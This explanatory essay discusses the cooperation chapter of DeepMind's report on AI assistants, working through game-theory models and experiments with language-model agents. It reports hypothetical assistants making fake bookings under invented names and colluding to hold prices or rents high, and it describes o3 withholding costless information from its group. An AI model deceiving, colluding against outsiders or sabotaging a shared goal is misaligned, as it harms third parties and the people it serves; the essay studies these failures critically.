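# Cooperation and collective action among AI assistants in Google DeepMind's ethics report

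## What the report's chapter on cooperation argues

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and also acts for a person, for example by finding a flight, filling in the form and paying. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, is a report from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. Much of it concerns one assistant and one user, and subjects such as manipulation, privacy and trust. Chapter 14, "Cooperation", by Edward Hughes, Geoff Keeling, Allan Dafoe and Iason Gabriel, considers what happens when a whole population has assistants that must deal with one another. Its central claim is that assistants can each serve their own user well and still, between them, leave everyone worse off.

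The chapter is a forecast. Few assistants of this kind existed when the report came out in April 2024, and Gabriel and colleagues describe their method as speculative. They make predictions from present evidence because they think anyone who waits for certainty will probably act too late.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with that user's expectations. "Function" here means what the developers intend the system to do, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant. The definition has no moral content, so it doesn't require an assistant to benefit its user or anyone else. The assistant works within its user's goals and should not set its own. Its principal is the person, family or small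 firm it acts for.

An assistant is user-aligned when it acts in the interests of its own user, whatever the effect on others. Elsewhere in the report, Gabriel and colleagues use a wider notion of alignment between the assistant, the user, the developer and society. By that definition, an assistant that unduly favours its user at society's expense is already misaligned, so all of Chapter 14 could be treated as a discussion of alignment. The chapter instead treats cooperation as a separate problem, with good reason, because whether a given booking or bid does harm often depends on what all the other assistants are doing, which inspecting a single assistant can't reveal.

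### Rita, Robert and the restaurant

Rita and Robert are meeting for a meal, and each has told an assistant to find the restaurant. Rita's assistant has a record that she loves Japanese food, and Robert's has a record that he prefers Italian. Perhaps the town has only two restaurants, one for sushi and one for pizza. The assistants could exchange preferences and look for a compromise, but Rita may not want Robert to know hers. They could also roll dice, or agree on sushi tonight and pizza next time. Or one assistant could try to persuade the other, or book a split second earlier and present the choice as settled.

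Hughes and his co-authors adapt this from an old game theory puzzle, "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people would rather go to a concert together than apart but disagree about which concert. Sushi together and pizza together are both equilibria, meaning that neither person gains by changing their choice alone. Coordinating is difficult because there are two equilibria and Rita and Robert rank them differently.

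The chapter describes four capacities that would help AI assistants cooperate. The list comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for the study of how AI systems can help people and machines reach jointly better outcomes. *Understanding* is the ability to work out what the other side wants and can do, even when some of that information is private. *Communication* covers what to disclose, whether to persuade, and how to keep one's own principal informed. *Commitment* means binding oneself to a course of action, and it is credible when others can see it and believe it. *Institutions* are the rules, norms and conventions that the parties can rely on, such as taking turns.

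Commitment is the least familiar of these, and Dafoe and colleagues illustrate it with an everyday example. A driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the road. She would let the cars behind her pass if their drivers could credibly promise not to take the space, but they can't, so everybody waits.

### Inequality

Hughes and his co-authors then discuss five areas of risk and opportunity, which they offer as a sample, not a full list. The first is equality. Assistants cost money and depend on good networks and data centres, so richer people and places are likely to get more out of them. Assistants may also displace people whose job is to assist.

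Unlike the first two worries, the third is specific to cooperation. If people with assistants find it easier to arrange meetings with each other, they will tend to favour each other's company and form a new in-group that trusts outsiders less and treats them less fairly. Assistants also give their users a broader advantage than the telephone gave its owners, because they can do the shopping, write job applications and negotiate the rent as well.

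The authors weigh this against some evidence that lower-skilled workers may gain the most from AI help. They also draw hope from software in general, because one person's use does not leave less for others, so billionaires and median earners end up with the same search engine. They propose shaping the technology while its design and rules are still open. For instance, governments could legislate for accessibility.

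The comparison with search engines looks weaker now. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that newer systems rely more on computation when they are used, so paying more may improve performance much more directly. When two assistants bargain with each other, the richer user may then have the stronger negotiator.

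### Commitment

Suppose Rita's assistant can commit itself to sushi or nothing, and Robert's assistant can verify this. Robert's best reply is then to eat sushi. Hughes and his co-authors compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must swerve or die. For the user, the most successful assistant is therefore the one that commits fastest and most firmly, so rival providers have a motive to race each other to build one.

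Robert, meanwhile, has lost a choice. He may come to trust Rita less, and neither of them may notice that the assistants were to blame. This hardly matters for one dinner, but the authors ask the reader to imagine that Rita and Robert are elected representatives who must divide public money between education and social care, and who have left the details to their assistants.

Assistants could use the same ability for good, by making promises that others can check. They could then reach Pareto improvements (changes that make someone better off and no one worse off) that people could not otherwise trust each other to deliver. They could also search through far more possible deals, on trade or carbon credits for example, than negotiators can cover face to face.

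The chapter offers little on remedies here. It calls for research into the effects but proposes no rule about which commitments an assistant may make. Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that commitments which several parties enter together, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments which one party makes alone. Hammond and colleagues would limit the domains in which AI systems may commit themselves, keep people involved where the stakes are high, and let agents renegotiate when circumstances change. They also recognise that some commitments are credible only because no human can intervene, so keeping people involved may remove part of the benefit.

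### Collective action problems and the reach of law

In a collective action problem, or social dilemma, everyone does best if everyone cooperates, but each can gain by defecting while the others cooperate. Cooperating means giving something up to benefit the group, and defecting means taking the private gain instead. Hughes and his co-authors give the example of a neighbourhood fireworks show whose organisers sell tickets, although people can see it perfectly well from the street. An assistant that considers only its user's interest has no reason to recommend buying a ticket, and will tend to recommend watching from the street.

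Law settles some of these dilemmas. Whether to pay for goods in a shop is one, and there the path for assistants is fairly clear: developers build the legal standard into the model as a constraint on its behaviour. A regulator would have to impose the constraint, or the developers agree on it among themselves, with penalties heavy enough that no provider can win customers by defecting on their behalf. (Without the penalties, the providers would face a collective action problem of their own.)

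Other dilemmas can't be handled this way. How far each country should give up polluting energy, for example, depends on the wider social setting and on what other countries do, and the right answer changes as they change. The authors therefore doubt that anyone could list in advance the constraints that would guarantee ethical behaviour. In ordinary life, norms and the fear of a bad reputation often restrain people where the law cannot. An assistant may not be restrained by either, and the authors worry that assistants will give a great many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without those restraints. They cite software that buys up tickets for resale as an existing example.

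Three examples about bookings show the problem becoming harder to prevent with rules. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and another of the report's authors, gave the first to Hendrix (2024), in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*. A user asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary, and the assistant makes 50 further reservations under invented names to keep the other tables empty. A rule against false bookings would deal with that. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This involves no lying, and one such user is only a nuisance, but a town full of them would make reservations worthless. In the announcement of the report, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) describe thousands of assistants trying to book the same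 service for their users at the same moment and possibly crashing the system. Each of those bookings is honest and reasonable, so a rule about individual bookings would have nothing to forbid.

As a remedy, Hughes and his co-authors propose giving assistants social norms in a form that carries over to unfamiliar situations and adapts as new norms appear. This is a research goal, and they do not describe a method for achieving it. Gabriel was a little more concrete in his conversation with Hendrix, where he mentioned interaction protocols for assistants and fair arrangements such as turn-taking.

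The chapter also describes ways assistants could help people cooperate. Users might volunteer information so that networked assistants can route cars around congestion, or run household appliances when green electricity is plentiful. Assistants might also mediate, helping groups agree on public investment or find political common ground. Collective efforts often fail because too few people start them, and assistants could bring together the loosely connected people these efforts need.

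### Institutions and the doubt about laboratory studies

Hughes and his co-authors call the deployment of assistants a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for a problem whose solution nobody can foresee and which people must solve through repeated attempts, learning from each one. A powerful general-purpose technology is likely to disturb the conventions and institutions that keep a society stable, in ways that are hard to predict. They see an opportunity for institutions to build a framework for managing general-purpose AI as it spreads.

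The chapter on cooperation starts with scepticism about any pre-release claim that an assistant is safe. According to the chapter, laboratory tests are necessary and may largely settle whether one assistant is aligned with one user, but small controlled experiments cannot model effects at scales from two friends at dinner to a national economy. The report's chapter on evaluation adds that some harms are too subtle to measure in a single exchange, or arise only at scale, so only a study of the wider system will detect them. Gabriel and colleagues also warn about tests borrowed from psychology, including tests of whether a language model is "cooperative". These tests rely on assumptions about human minds that may not hold for a machine, and the right answers may have been in the model's training data.

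This strong doubt is in some tension with the end of Chapter 14, where the same authors approvingly cite laboratory work on cooperation among people and AI agents and invite a "rigorous empirical study" of the problem. The two positions are compatible if we expect less from the experiments. A small study can show that a certain failure is possible and what causes it, without establishing how common or harmful it will be in a society of millions.

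The authors want continuous monitoring of assistants' effects on society, with special attention to the people most affected, including those who have no assistant. The measures used will have to change as assistants and their users change. The authors also want independent regulation modelled on aviation, where the industry reports its mistakes openly and learns from them, and regulators can order a recall. A regulator of assistants might likewise need the power to make a developer "roll back" a release. Acting quickly matters because undesirable features become harder to remove once a society has adapted to them.

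### Runaway processes

A runaway process is a feedback loop among interacting agents that speeds itself up. Hughes and his co-authors' model case is the flash crash of May 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which trading algorithms played a part. They also draw examples from other areas. When programs on a computer compete for memory, for instance, the machine spends its time swapping data in and out, which slows the work that would have ended the competition and so makes it worse. Because assistants, users, non-users and other software will all react to one another, the authors expect many opportunities for such loops, and expect them to be hard to predict.

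The chapter also argues that cooperation, once lost, may be hard to restore. Models of how cooperation evolves suggest that a small worsening of social conditions can sometimes tip a group from a cooperative equilibrium into one where most people defect. For cooperation to return, conditions must then become better than they were before the collapse, so prevention matters more than repair. The chapter proposes research to spot feedback loops early, studies of which capabilities damp or amplify them, and "circuit breakers" like those that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast.

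Feedback loops can also be beneficial. If assistants help people find new ideas, and those ideas are used to train the next assistants, discoveries may build on one another. The authors hope cooperation will improve in a similar way, as assistants accumulate skills that help people work together.

### From one assistant to a moving system

The chapter closes with a contrast that its authors call a caricature. User alignment is a problem of constrained optimisation, in which the user's goals define what to maximise and society's values set the limits. In symbols (which are not in the chapter), the assistant picks the action *a* from a permitted set *C* that maximises *U*(*a*), the user's benefit. Cooperation is a dynamical system, in which user *i*'s benefit, *U*ᵢ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), depends on the actions of all *n* parties, and each party adjusts its action over time in response to the others.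 Studying cooperation means finding where such a system settles and whether new assistants move it to a better or a worse equilibrium.

If the contrast holds, work on *U* and *C* for a single assistant is not enough, however good it is. An assistant may pass every test its developer sets and still help change a whole society's habits. Hughes and his co-authors accept that data on such changes cost far more to collect than data on one person and one chatbot, but they ask that research on cooperation be given the same weight as research on user alignment.

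The report's final chapter recommends that developers and researchers prioritize research on the multi-agent effects of assistants: what happens when assistants with different principals interact, how to avoid coordination failures, and how assistants could promote cooperation among people. Gabriel and colleagues call avoiding such failures a neglected topic. Their summary of coordination risks is narrower than the discussion in Chapter 14. It includes collective action problems, commitments that pressure third parties, and feedback loops, but lists inequality separately. A year later, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) returned to social coordination, along with safety and human–machine relationships, in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, published in *Nature*.

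### The missing word

Chapter 14 does not use the word "collusion", which means cooperation among some parties at the expense of others, such as customers or the public. Two of the chapter's authors were familiar with this danger. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues listed "Exclusion and Collusion" first among the possible downsides of Cooperative AI. Their examples include students who share answers in an exam and firms that coordinate their prices, and they cited research suggesting that pricing software may raise the risk of collusion even when the firms never communicate. Chapter 14 does discuss coercion, another item on that list, under commitment, and it touches on exclusion when it describes assistant users as an in-group.

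Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate kind of failure. They sort the failures of multi-agent systems first by whether cooperation is desirable in the setting, and then by how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to act together, as when drivers who all want to avoid a crash follow different rules about which side of the road to use. They use "conflict" for any failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives partly differ, from a lawsuit to an overfished lake. Collusion is cooperation in a setting, such as a market, where nobody outside the group wants it. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Hughes co-led the section on conflict and Gabriel advised on other parts, so this later scheme is partly the work of the same people. Some of the five areas in Chapter 14 fit into it better than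 others.

| Area in Chapter 14 | Place in the scheme of Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Equality and inequality | No failure mode; an ethical implication, "agentic inequality" |
| Commitment | Conflict, where it serves coercion; also a risk factor |
| Collective action problems | Conflict |
| Institutional responsibilities | No failure mode; a matter of governance and a source of remedies |
| Runaway processes | A risk factor, "destabilising dynamics" |

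The failures Chapter 14 covers are therefore mostly conflicts, and miscoordination is nearly absent. The closest example is Rita and Robert, who both want to eat together but disagree about the food, so their case borders on conflict. This gap may matter less over time, because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. The same improvements could make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want.

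That makes the lack of discussion of collusion a serious gap. Dafoe and colleagues argued that better cooperative skills do good on balance, because skill at coercion tends to cancel out when everyone has it, while skill at cooperation adds up. But they called this a hypothesis and confined it to gains in skill that are large and broadly distributed, so it gives little reassurance where only one side of a market has the skill. Two landlords' assistants that work together to keep rents high are serving their principals well, and they use the same four capacities as Rita's and Robert's assistants. Hughes and his co-authors would plainly reject such a pact, because they want cooperation that benefits society as a whole. Of the remedies they propose, monitoring effects on people outside the arrangement, in this case the tenants, is the most likely to reveal it.

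## What game theory shows

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses the term "delegation game" for cases where several people delegate their choices to machines that then interact. Small games with invented numbers are enough to check Chapter 14's central claim that loyal assistants can together make everyone worse off, which holds in some games but not in others.

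### The shared pot

In a public goods game with three users, each user has 1 unit of money, which their assistant either pays into a common pot or keeps. An organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides the result equally among all three users, including any whose assistant paid nothing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to make language models cooperate, uses the same payoffs.

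| What the other two assistants do | User's payoff if own assistant pays | User's payoff if own assistant keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 1.5 | 2 |
| One pays | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither pays | 0.5 | 1 |

In every row, keeping the unit earns the user half a unit more than paying it into the pot. A unit in the pot grows to 1.5, but only a third of that, 0.5, comes back to the user who gave it. An assistant that considers only its own user's payoff therefore keeps the unit, whatever it expects the others to do. If all three assistants do this, each user ends up with 1 unit, when each would have had 1.5 if all three had paid.

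So the chapter's claim holds in this game, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, because none of the assistants has made a mistake. But if the multiplier were above 3, each user's own share would exceed the unit put in, and purely user-aligned assistants would all contribute.

### Dinner and chicken

Rita and Robert's dinner is a different kind of game. Suppose a shared meal is worth 2 to the person who gets their favourite food and 1 to the other, and eating apart is worth 0 to both. If their assistants choose the restaurant by a coin flip that both can see, each user gets 1.5 on average. Neither assistant gains by going against the coin while the other follows it, because their users would then eat apart.

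Without a shared coin, the assistants might each randomise separately. In the equilibrium where they do, each picks its own user's favourite restaurant two times out of three. They then choose the same restaurant only four times in nine, and each user gets an average payoff of 2/3. Rita and Robert would both do better if just one of them always gave in to the other's taste.

Commitment can also solve the problem. If Rita's assistant commits to sushi first, she gets 2 and Robert gets 1. That is unfair to Robert, but it is still better than the 2/3 he could expect if the assistants randomised separately. The outcome is worse if both assistants commit, each to its own user's favourite, because both users then eat alone.

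In the game of chicken, both players do badly if both commit to the aggressive move. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. If only one sends its army, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they get 1 each, and if both do, they go to war and get −3 each. A visible commitment to invade wins only if the other side hasn't made one too, and two assistants racing to commit may each lock in their demand before learning that the other has done so.

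Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a way to make such a clash less harmful. Each country has a commission that decides for it, as an assistant does for a user. The countries tell their commissions to leave the armies at home, to send only a political leader to make any claim, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were a war, worth −3. The commissions then face a game with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But whenever they would have started a war, two leaders meet in the desert instead, and each country actually gets 1. All the other results are unchanged.

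Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because it can't leave either country worse off and nobody has to predict how the commissions will play. This depends on two assumptions: that the commissions never pick an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each instruction must also depend on the other country giving the matching one. Otherwise a country that kept its army could invade an undefended neighbour, with payoffs of 5 for the invader and −5 for the neighbour.

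The countries therefore need to see each other's instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that are easier to check because anyone watching the game can detect a breach, such as "disarmament", a promise not to take certain actions. Making an assistant's code readable goes further. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, it might let agents verify cooperative commitments, but it might also make aggressive ones more credible and so more tempting.

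### A hundred assistants, two restaurants

Suppose 100 assistants each need a table for one user on the same evening, and the town has two restaurants with 50 tables each. If all the assistants run the same software on the same reviews and choose the same restaurant, only 50 people get a table, and the other restaurant stays empty. If each assistant flips its own coin, the split will usually be a little uneven, and on average about 96 people get a table. A booking service that assigned the tables would seat all 100.

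This is a congestion game, in which an option gets worse the more players choose it. Any one of the 100 assistants would help both its own user and everyone else by switching to the empty restaurant, so the user's interests don't conflict with the public's. But if all 100 reason the same way, they all switch and fill the other restaurant instead. Making the assistants more loyal to their users or more concerned for others won't fix this.

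Similarity causes the harm here, even though it helps in some other games. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), for example, studies players who cooperate because they know they are alike, and so expect the other to do whatever they do. But in a town with limited tables, making the same choice is the problem. Fixing it doesn't require different software, because identical assistants that each flip their own coin do almost as well as a central planner.

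### Devices that make cooperation pay

A shared coin flip would be useless in the pot game. Tewolde and colleagues list it with two other common devices that can't resolve such dilemmas, non-binding talk and a commitment by only one player. With any of the three, a player still earns more by keeping the unit than by contributing it, whatever the others do, so a useful device must change what an assistant can expect to gain by defecting.

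**Repetition** can make cooperation worthwhile because an assistant that defects now loses later gains. Suppose the same three assistants meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, so they can expect five rounds in all. Each assistant contributes its unit until somebody fails to, and keeps it from then on. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. An assistant that always contributes earns its user 7.5 on average. One that defects immediately earns 2 in the first round and 1 in each of the four further rounds it can expect, for a total of 6. If the chance of another round falls below one half, defecting earns more. The assistants also mustn't know which round is the last, or they would all defect in it, then have no reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first.

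With **reputation**, assistants rely on a shared record instead of repeated encounters with the same partners. Every assistant starts with a good name and loses it by keeping its unit when both partners have good names. The others then refuse to pay in any round that includes someone with a bad name. For this to work, an assistant must know both whether a new partner once refused to pay and whom that partner was facing at the time, since refusing to pay alongside a known defector is punishment and deserves no blame. Someone who always pays, even alongside defectors, is a subtler kind of free rider because they leave the unpleasant work of punishing to others.

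A **mediator** is a third party to which players may delegate their decisions, and which acts according to who has delegated. In the pot game, it could announce that it will pay in all three units if all three users' assistants delegate to it, and pay in nothing if only one or two do. Delegating then carries no risk. If the others delegate too, the user gets 1.5, and if they don't, the mediator defects on the user's behalf, as the assistant would have done anyway.

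A **contract** changes the payoffs directly. For example, everyone who pays into the pot could collect 0.3 from each of the other two users. Paying still costs a user 0.5 net, but it now brings in 0.6, so paying is the better choice whatever the others do. When all three pay, the side payments cancel out and everyone has 1.5. Tewolde and colleagues note that side payments that each player promises independently don't achieve this in the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the problem. Many contract designs therefore take effect only once the players have accepted them.

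The last device is specific to software, because programs can read each other's instructions. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate even if they meet only once. A player who submits a different program faces a defector and does worse than by cooperating. With three users, each program would check both of the others.

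Exact matching is brittle because two programs that differ by a comma will defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a more flexible program, which cooperates with some small probability without simulating its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. The simulated opponent may start its own simulation, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating and the chain ends. This fails in the pot game because each program must simulate two others, each of those simulates two more, and the number of simulations can keep growing.

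Tennenholtz also proves, more generally, that programs can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In the pot game that minimum is 1. Readable code can therefore sustain exploitative outcomes as well as fair ones. For example, two users could always pay while the third always keeps, for payoffs of 1, 1 and 2. This is an equilibrium because the programs would punish either payer for stopping.

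### The theorem, and two sellers

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. In any game, if some combination of actions would make every player better off than an existing equilibrium does, adding any one of these four devices creates a new equilibrium with those better payoffs, even if the combination was not an equilibrium in the original game. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation also needs the full record of partners' partners. In the new equilibrium, players would still have reason to carry out their threats if someone defected.

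The theorem guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect throughout and reject every contract. "Better off" refers only to the players.

In another game, two sellers have assistants that set their prices. If both price high, each seller earns 3, and if both price low, each earns 1. A seller who undercuts a high-priced rival earns 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Pricing low is always better for the individual seller, just as keeping the unit was in the pot game, so competition holds prices down. High prices would give the sellers 4 more in total but would cost buyers 5.

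The whole theorem applies to this game. The sellers' assistants can threaten to price low forever after a single undercut, keep a record of who undercut whom, let a common mediator set their prices, agree on side payments, or check that they run identical code. With a grim trigger, high prices hold if the chance of another round is at least one third. Contributions to the pot needed a chance of at least one half, so on these numbers collusion is easier to sustain than the public good. A court would presumably refuse to enforce a contract to keep prices high, but the assistants could still use the other four devices.

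The game leaves out the buyers, so nothing in it shows that this cooperation is harmful. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents who disregard others can reduce everyone's welfare, give collusion as an example, and advise caution in using their work.

### Why lost cooperation may stay lost

Chapter 14 raises concerns about tipping points because cooperation may show hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (Hintze and Adami, 2012), one of the chapter's sources, simulated 1,024 players who met in groups of five to play the pot game. Players inherited a tendency to contribute and a tendency to punish those who didn't, and the more successful players left more offspring. Punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by a quarter as much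 as it reduced the offender's.

In groups of five without punishment, contributing is worthwhile only if the multiplier is above 5. In the theory behind the simulation, punishers lower that threshold to 5 − 4*p*, where *p* is the share of players who punish. If a quarter of players punish, the threshold is 4. A population of cooperators contains some punishers, who help protect it when conditions get worse. Punishers have died out in a population of defectors, so a few newcomers who cooperate get no protection.

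When Hintze and Adami slowly lowered the multiplier, cooperation collapsed at about 4.15, but when they slowly raised it, players kept defecting well past that point. The gap was much smaller without punishment. Punishment can therefore also keep players defecting, and most of the devices above may share this drawback because they rely on some form of it.

In other models, the danger seems limited to certain conditions. Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation in changing environments*, simulated players on a network and gradually varied the temptation to defect. They found hysteresis only if the temptation reached a tipping point. Below that point, the change was fully reversible. The players in *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) are somewhat closer to AI assistants, because they learn by trial and error and have reputations. Near a critical point, identical conditions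 led to high or low cooperation depending on the random starting state. This is evidence of two stable states, but it doesn't show a collapse followed by a delayed recovery. The chapter is therefore right to warn of the possibility, but these models can't be used to estimate how close a society with assistants would be to a tipping point.

### Norms inside assistants or rules around them

Hughes and his co-authors want assistants to follow social norms. Tewolde and colleagues doubt that prosocial training or prompting will keep agents cooperative as they face real incentives and grow more capable. They would rather change the rules of interaction so that even a selfish agent cooperates.

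The pot game is a good argument for rules. If one provider trains its assistant to pay while the other two providers don't, its user ends up with 0.5 and the other users with 1.5. Both customers and the provider will notice. Tewolde and colleagues add that learning agents in one-off dilemmas tend to drift towards defection, and that prosocial methods depend on well-meaning users or providers to apply them. A mediator or a contract makes cooperation profitable, so competition between providers favours it. Either one also leaves every player free to act as before and doesn't require anyone to agree on what is moral.

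Norms have the advantage that an assistant can apply them in any encounter. Many encounters happen once, between strangers, with no mediator or contract available, as with the neighbourhood fireworks. Norms can also steer a group away from the bad equilibrium that the theorem does not remove, and they can protect outsiders, which rules that serve only the players cannot do.

The norms would not have to be perfectly altruistic, either. Paying into the pot costs an assistant's own user 0.5 and gives the other two users a total of 1, so an assistant will pay if it gives other people's gains more than half the weight it gives its own user's. In the pricing game, an assistant would prefer that all sellers set low prices rather than high ones if it gave the buyers' loss more than two fifths of the weight it gives its own seller's profit.

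Rules look stronger than norms where providers compete for users and only the players are affected. When sellers collude, however, buyers are affected too, and rules that helped the sellers' assistants cooperate would harm those buyers. A norm against collusion costs a seller 2 in profit each round, so it will probably last only if the law penalises sellers who abandon it. Chapter 14 already calls for such penalties where the law can define the offence. The disagreement is sharpest where the law can't, since somebody must still decide which kinds of cooperation the rules should help, and that is a question about norms.

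### Which game, and which equilibrium

We can't tell from theory alone which of these games a real assistant is playing. Booking a table is Rita and Robert's game when two friends want to eat together, and a congestion game when many people want to eat at eight. If people start reserving tables they may not use, it becomes a dilemma like the pot. The user's request may be the same in all three cases, and only other people's actions and payoffs differ. In *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025), Barfuss, Flack, Edward Hughes and colleagues say that much of the theory doesn't fully consider the complexity of individuals or the environment they act in, largely to keep the mathematics manageable.

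Knowing the game may not be enough to predict the outcome, because a game can have several equilibria. Sushi and pizza are both equilibria, and so are everyone paying and everyone defecting once the pot game has a mediator. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that there is no widely accepted procedure for choosing an action in such games. Two towns with the same assistants and restaurants could therefore develop quite different habits, which could only be learned by observing them.

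## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can observe such habits on a small scale by having language models play games whose payoffs they are told. Some experiments test whether agents cooperate when defecting would give them a higher payoff. Others test whether agents can share something with limited capacity, where they do best by making different choices.

### Cooperation when defection pays

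Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four dilemmas, including the pot game and the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. If the points stand for a user's interests, every agent was strictly user-aligned. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played each other in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions.

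When the models played once without a device, the five newer ones defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned at length first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though only about one time in five in the pot game. Tewolde and colleagues then added the devices one by one. In the table, 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually move to the models that earn the most.

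| Device | Gain with all six models equally common | Gain after users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners on record | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, simpler record | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, every device in the table can sustain full cooperation in these games, although with the simpler record the proof doesn't guarantee that players would have reason to carry out their threats. The gaps between the devices therefore come largely from how the models play. Repetition worked far less well when partners changed every round, even though agents could see a new partner's past moves. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. The fuller record that theory recommends made the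 results slightly worse. These findings are discouraging for assistants, which will often deal with strangers.

The agents wrote the contracts and the mediators' instructions themselves and voted on which proposal to use. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Mediators scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate to them. The experiment assumed perfect enforcement, so a contract always paid out and a mediator always did what it had announced.

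The last column supports the case for changing the rules rather than the agents' values. Competition drove out the more cooperative models when there was no device, but favoured cooperation when there was one.

### Help that costs nothing

Agents in those games may have defected because they were told to maximise their own points. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the conflict of interest by telling every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Ten copies of one model held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces. Agents could ask one another for missing pieces, and the sender lost nothing by answering because it kept a copy.

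With perfect play, a group finishes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but the more capable o3 reached 17%. Across the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, general ability had almost no correlation with the share of tasks finished, though eight are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time to separate inability from unwillingness. When software answered all requests, groups of o3 reached 95% of perfect play, so o3 could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the groups reached 15%. In its written reasoning, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for. GPT-4.1-mini mostly failed for lack of skill, reaching 14% even when software answered for it. The test is harder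 to interpret for o3-mini, which answered about 95% of requests in ordinary play but fell to 17% when software made the requests.

A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output. Spelling out the best procedure step by step raised it by 83%. The effect of the bonus agrees with Tewolde and colleagues' finding that changing the payoffs works well. The experiment also shows that a clearly stated shared goal doesn't guarantee cooperation, even when agents lose nothing by cooperating.

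### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found agents with the opposite fault of paying when they had no reason to. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise they all lose it with probability *p*. Splitting the target equally leaves each player with 20, while paying nothing leaves 40(1 − *p*) on average, so paying is better for the group only if *p* is above one half.

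Four of the five models paid about 20 per player at every risk above zero, and Grok 4.20 paid much more. When the risk was zero and the money could help nobody, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still paid.

This seems to conflict with the defection that Tewolde and colleagues observed, and the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) repeated the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with nine models, and all but GPT-4o defected almost every time. Two of the defectors, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, were among the models that paid at zero risk in the other study, though their settings may have been different.

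The games differ, because paying a fair share can be an equilibrium when the risk is high, whereas a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma always earns more by defecting. The prompts differ too. In their basic prompt, Huynh and colleagues wrote that the group "must" reach the target and didn't specify whose payoff mattered. Removing the moral language changed little. But when they added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's payments at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, and two other models also paid much less.

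That sentence doesn't remove the whole discrepancy. At a risk of 10%, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid about 20 units each, although a player who paid nothing would have kept at least 36 on average. A very cautious player might pay that much to avoid losing everything. But only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its fair share at high risk. The models may be defaulting to an equal split, which looks like cooperation when everyone does it.

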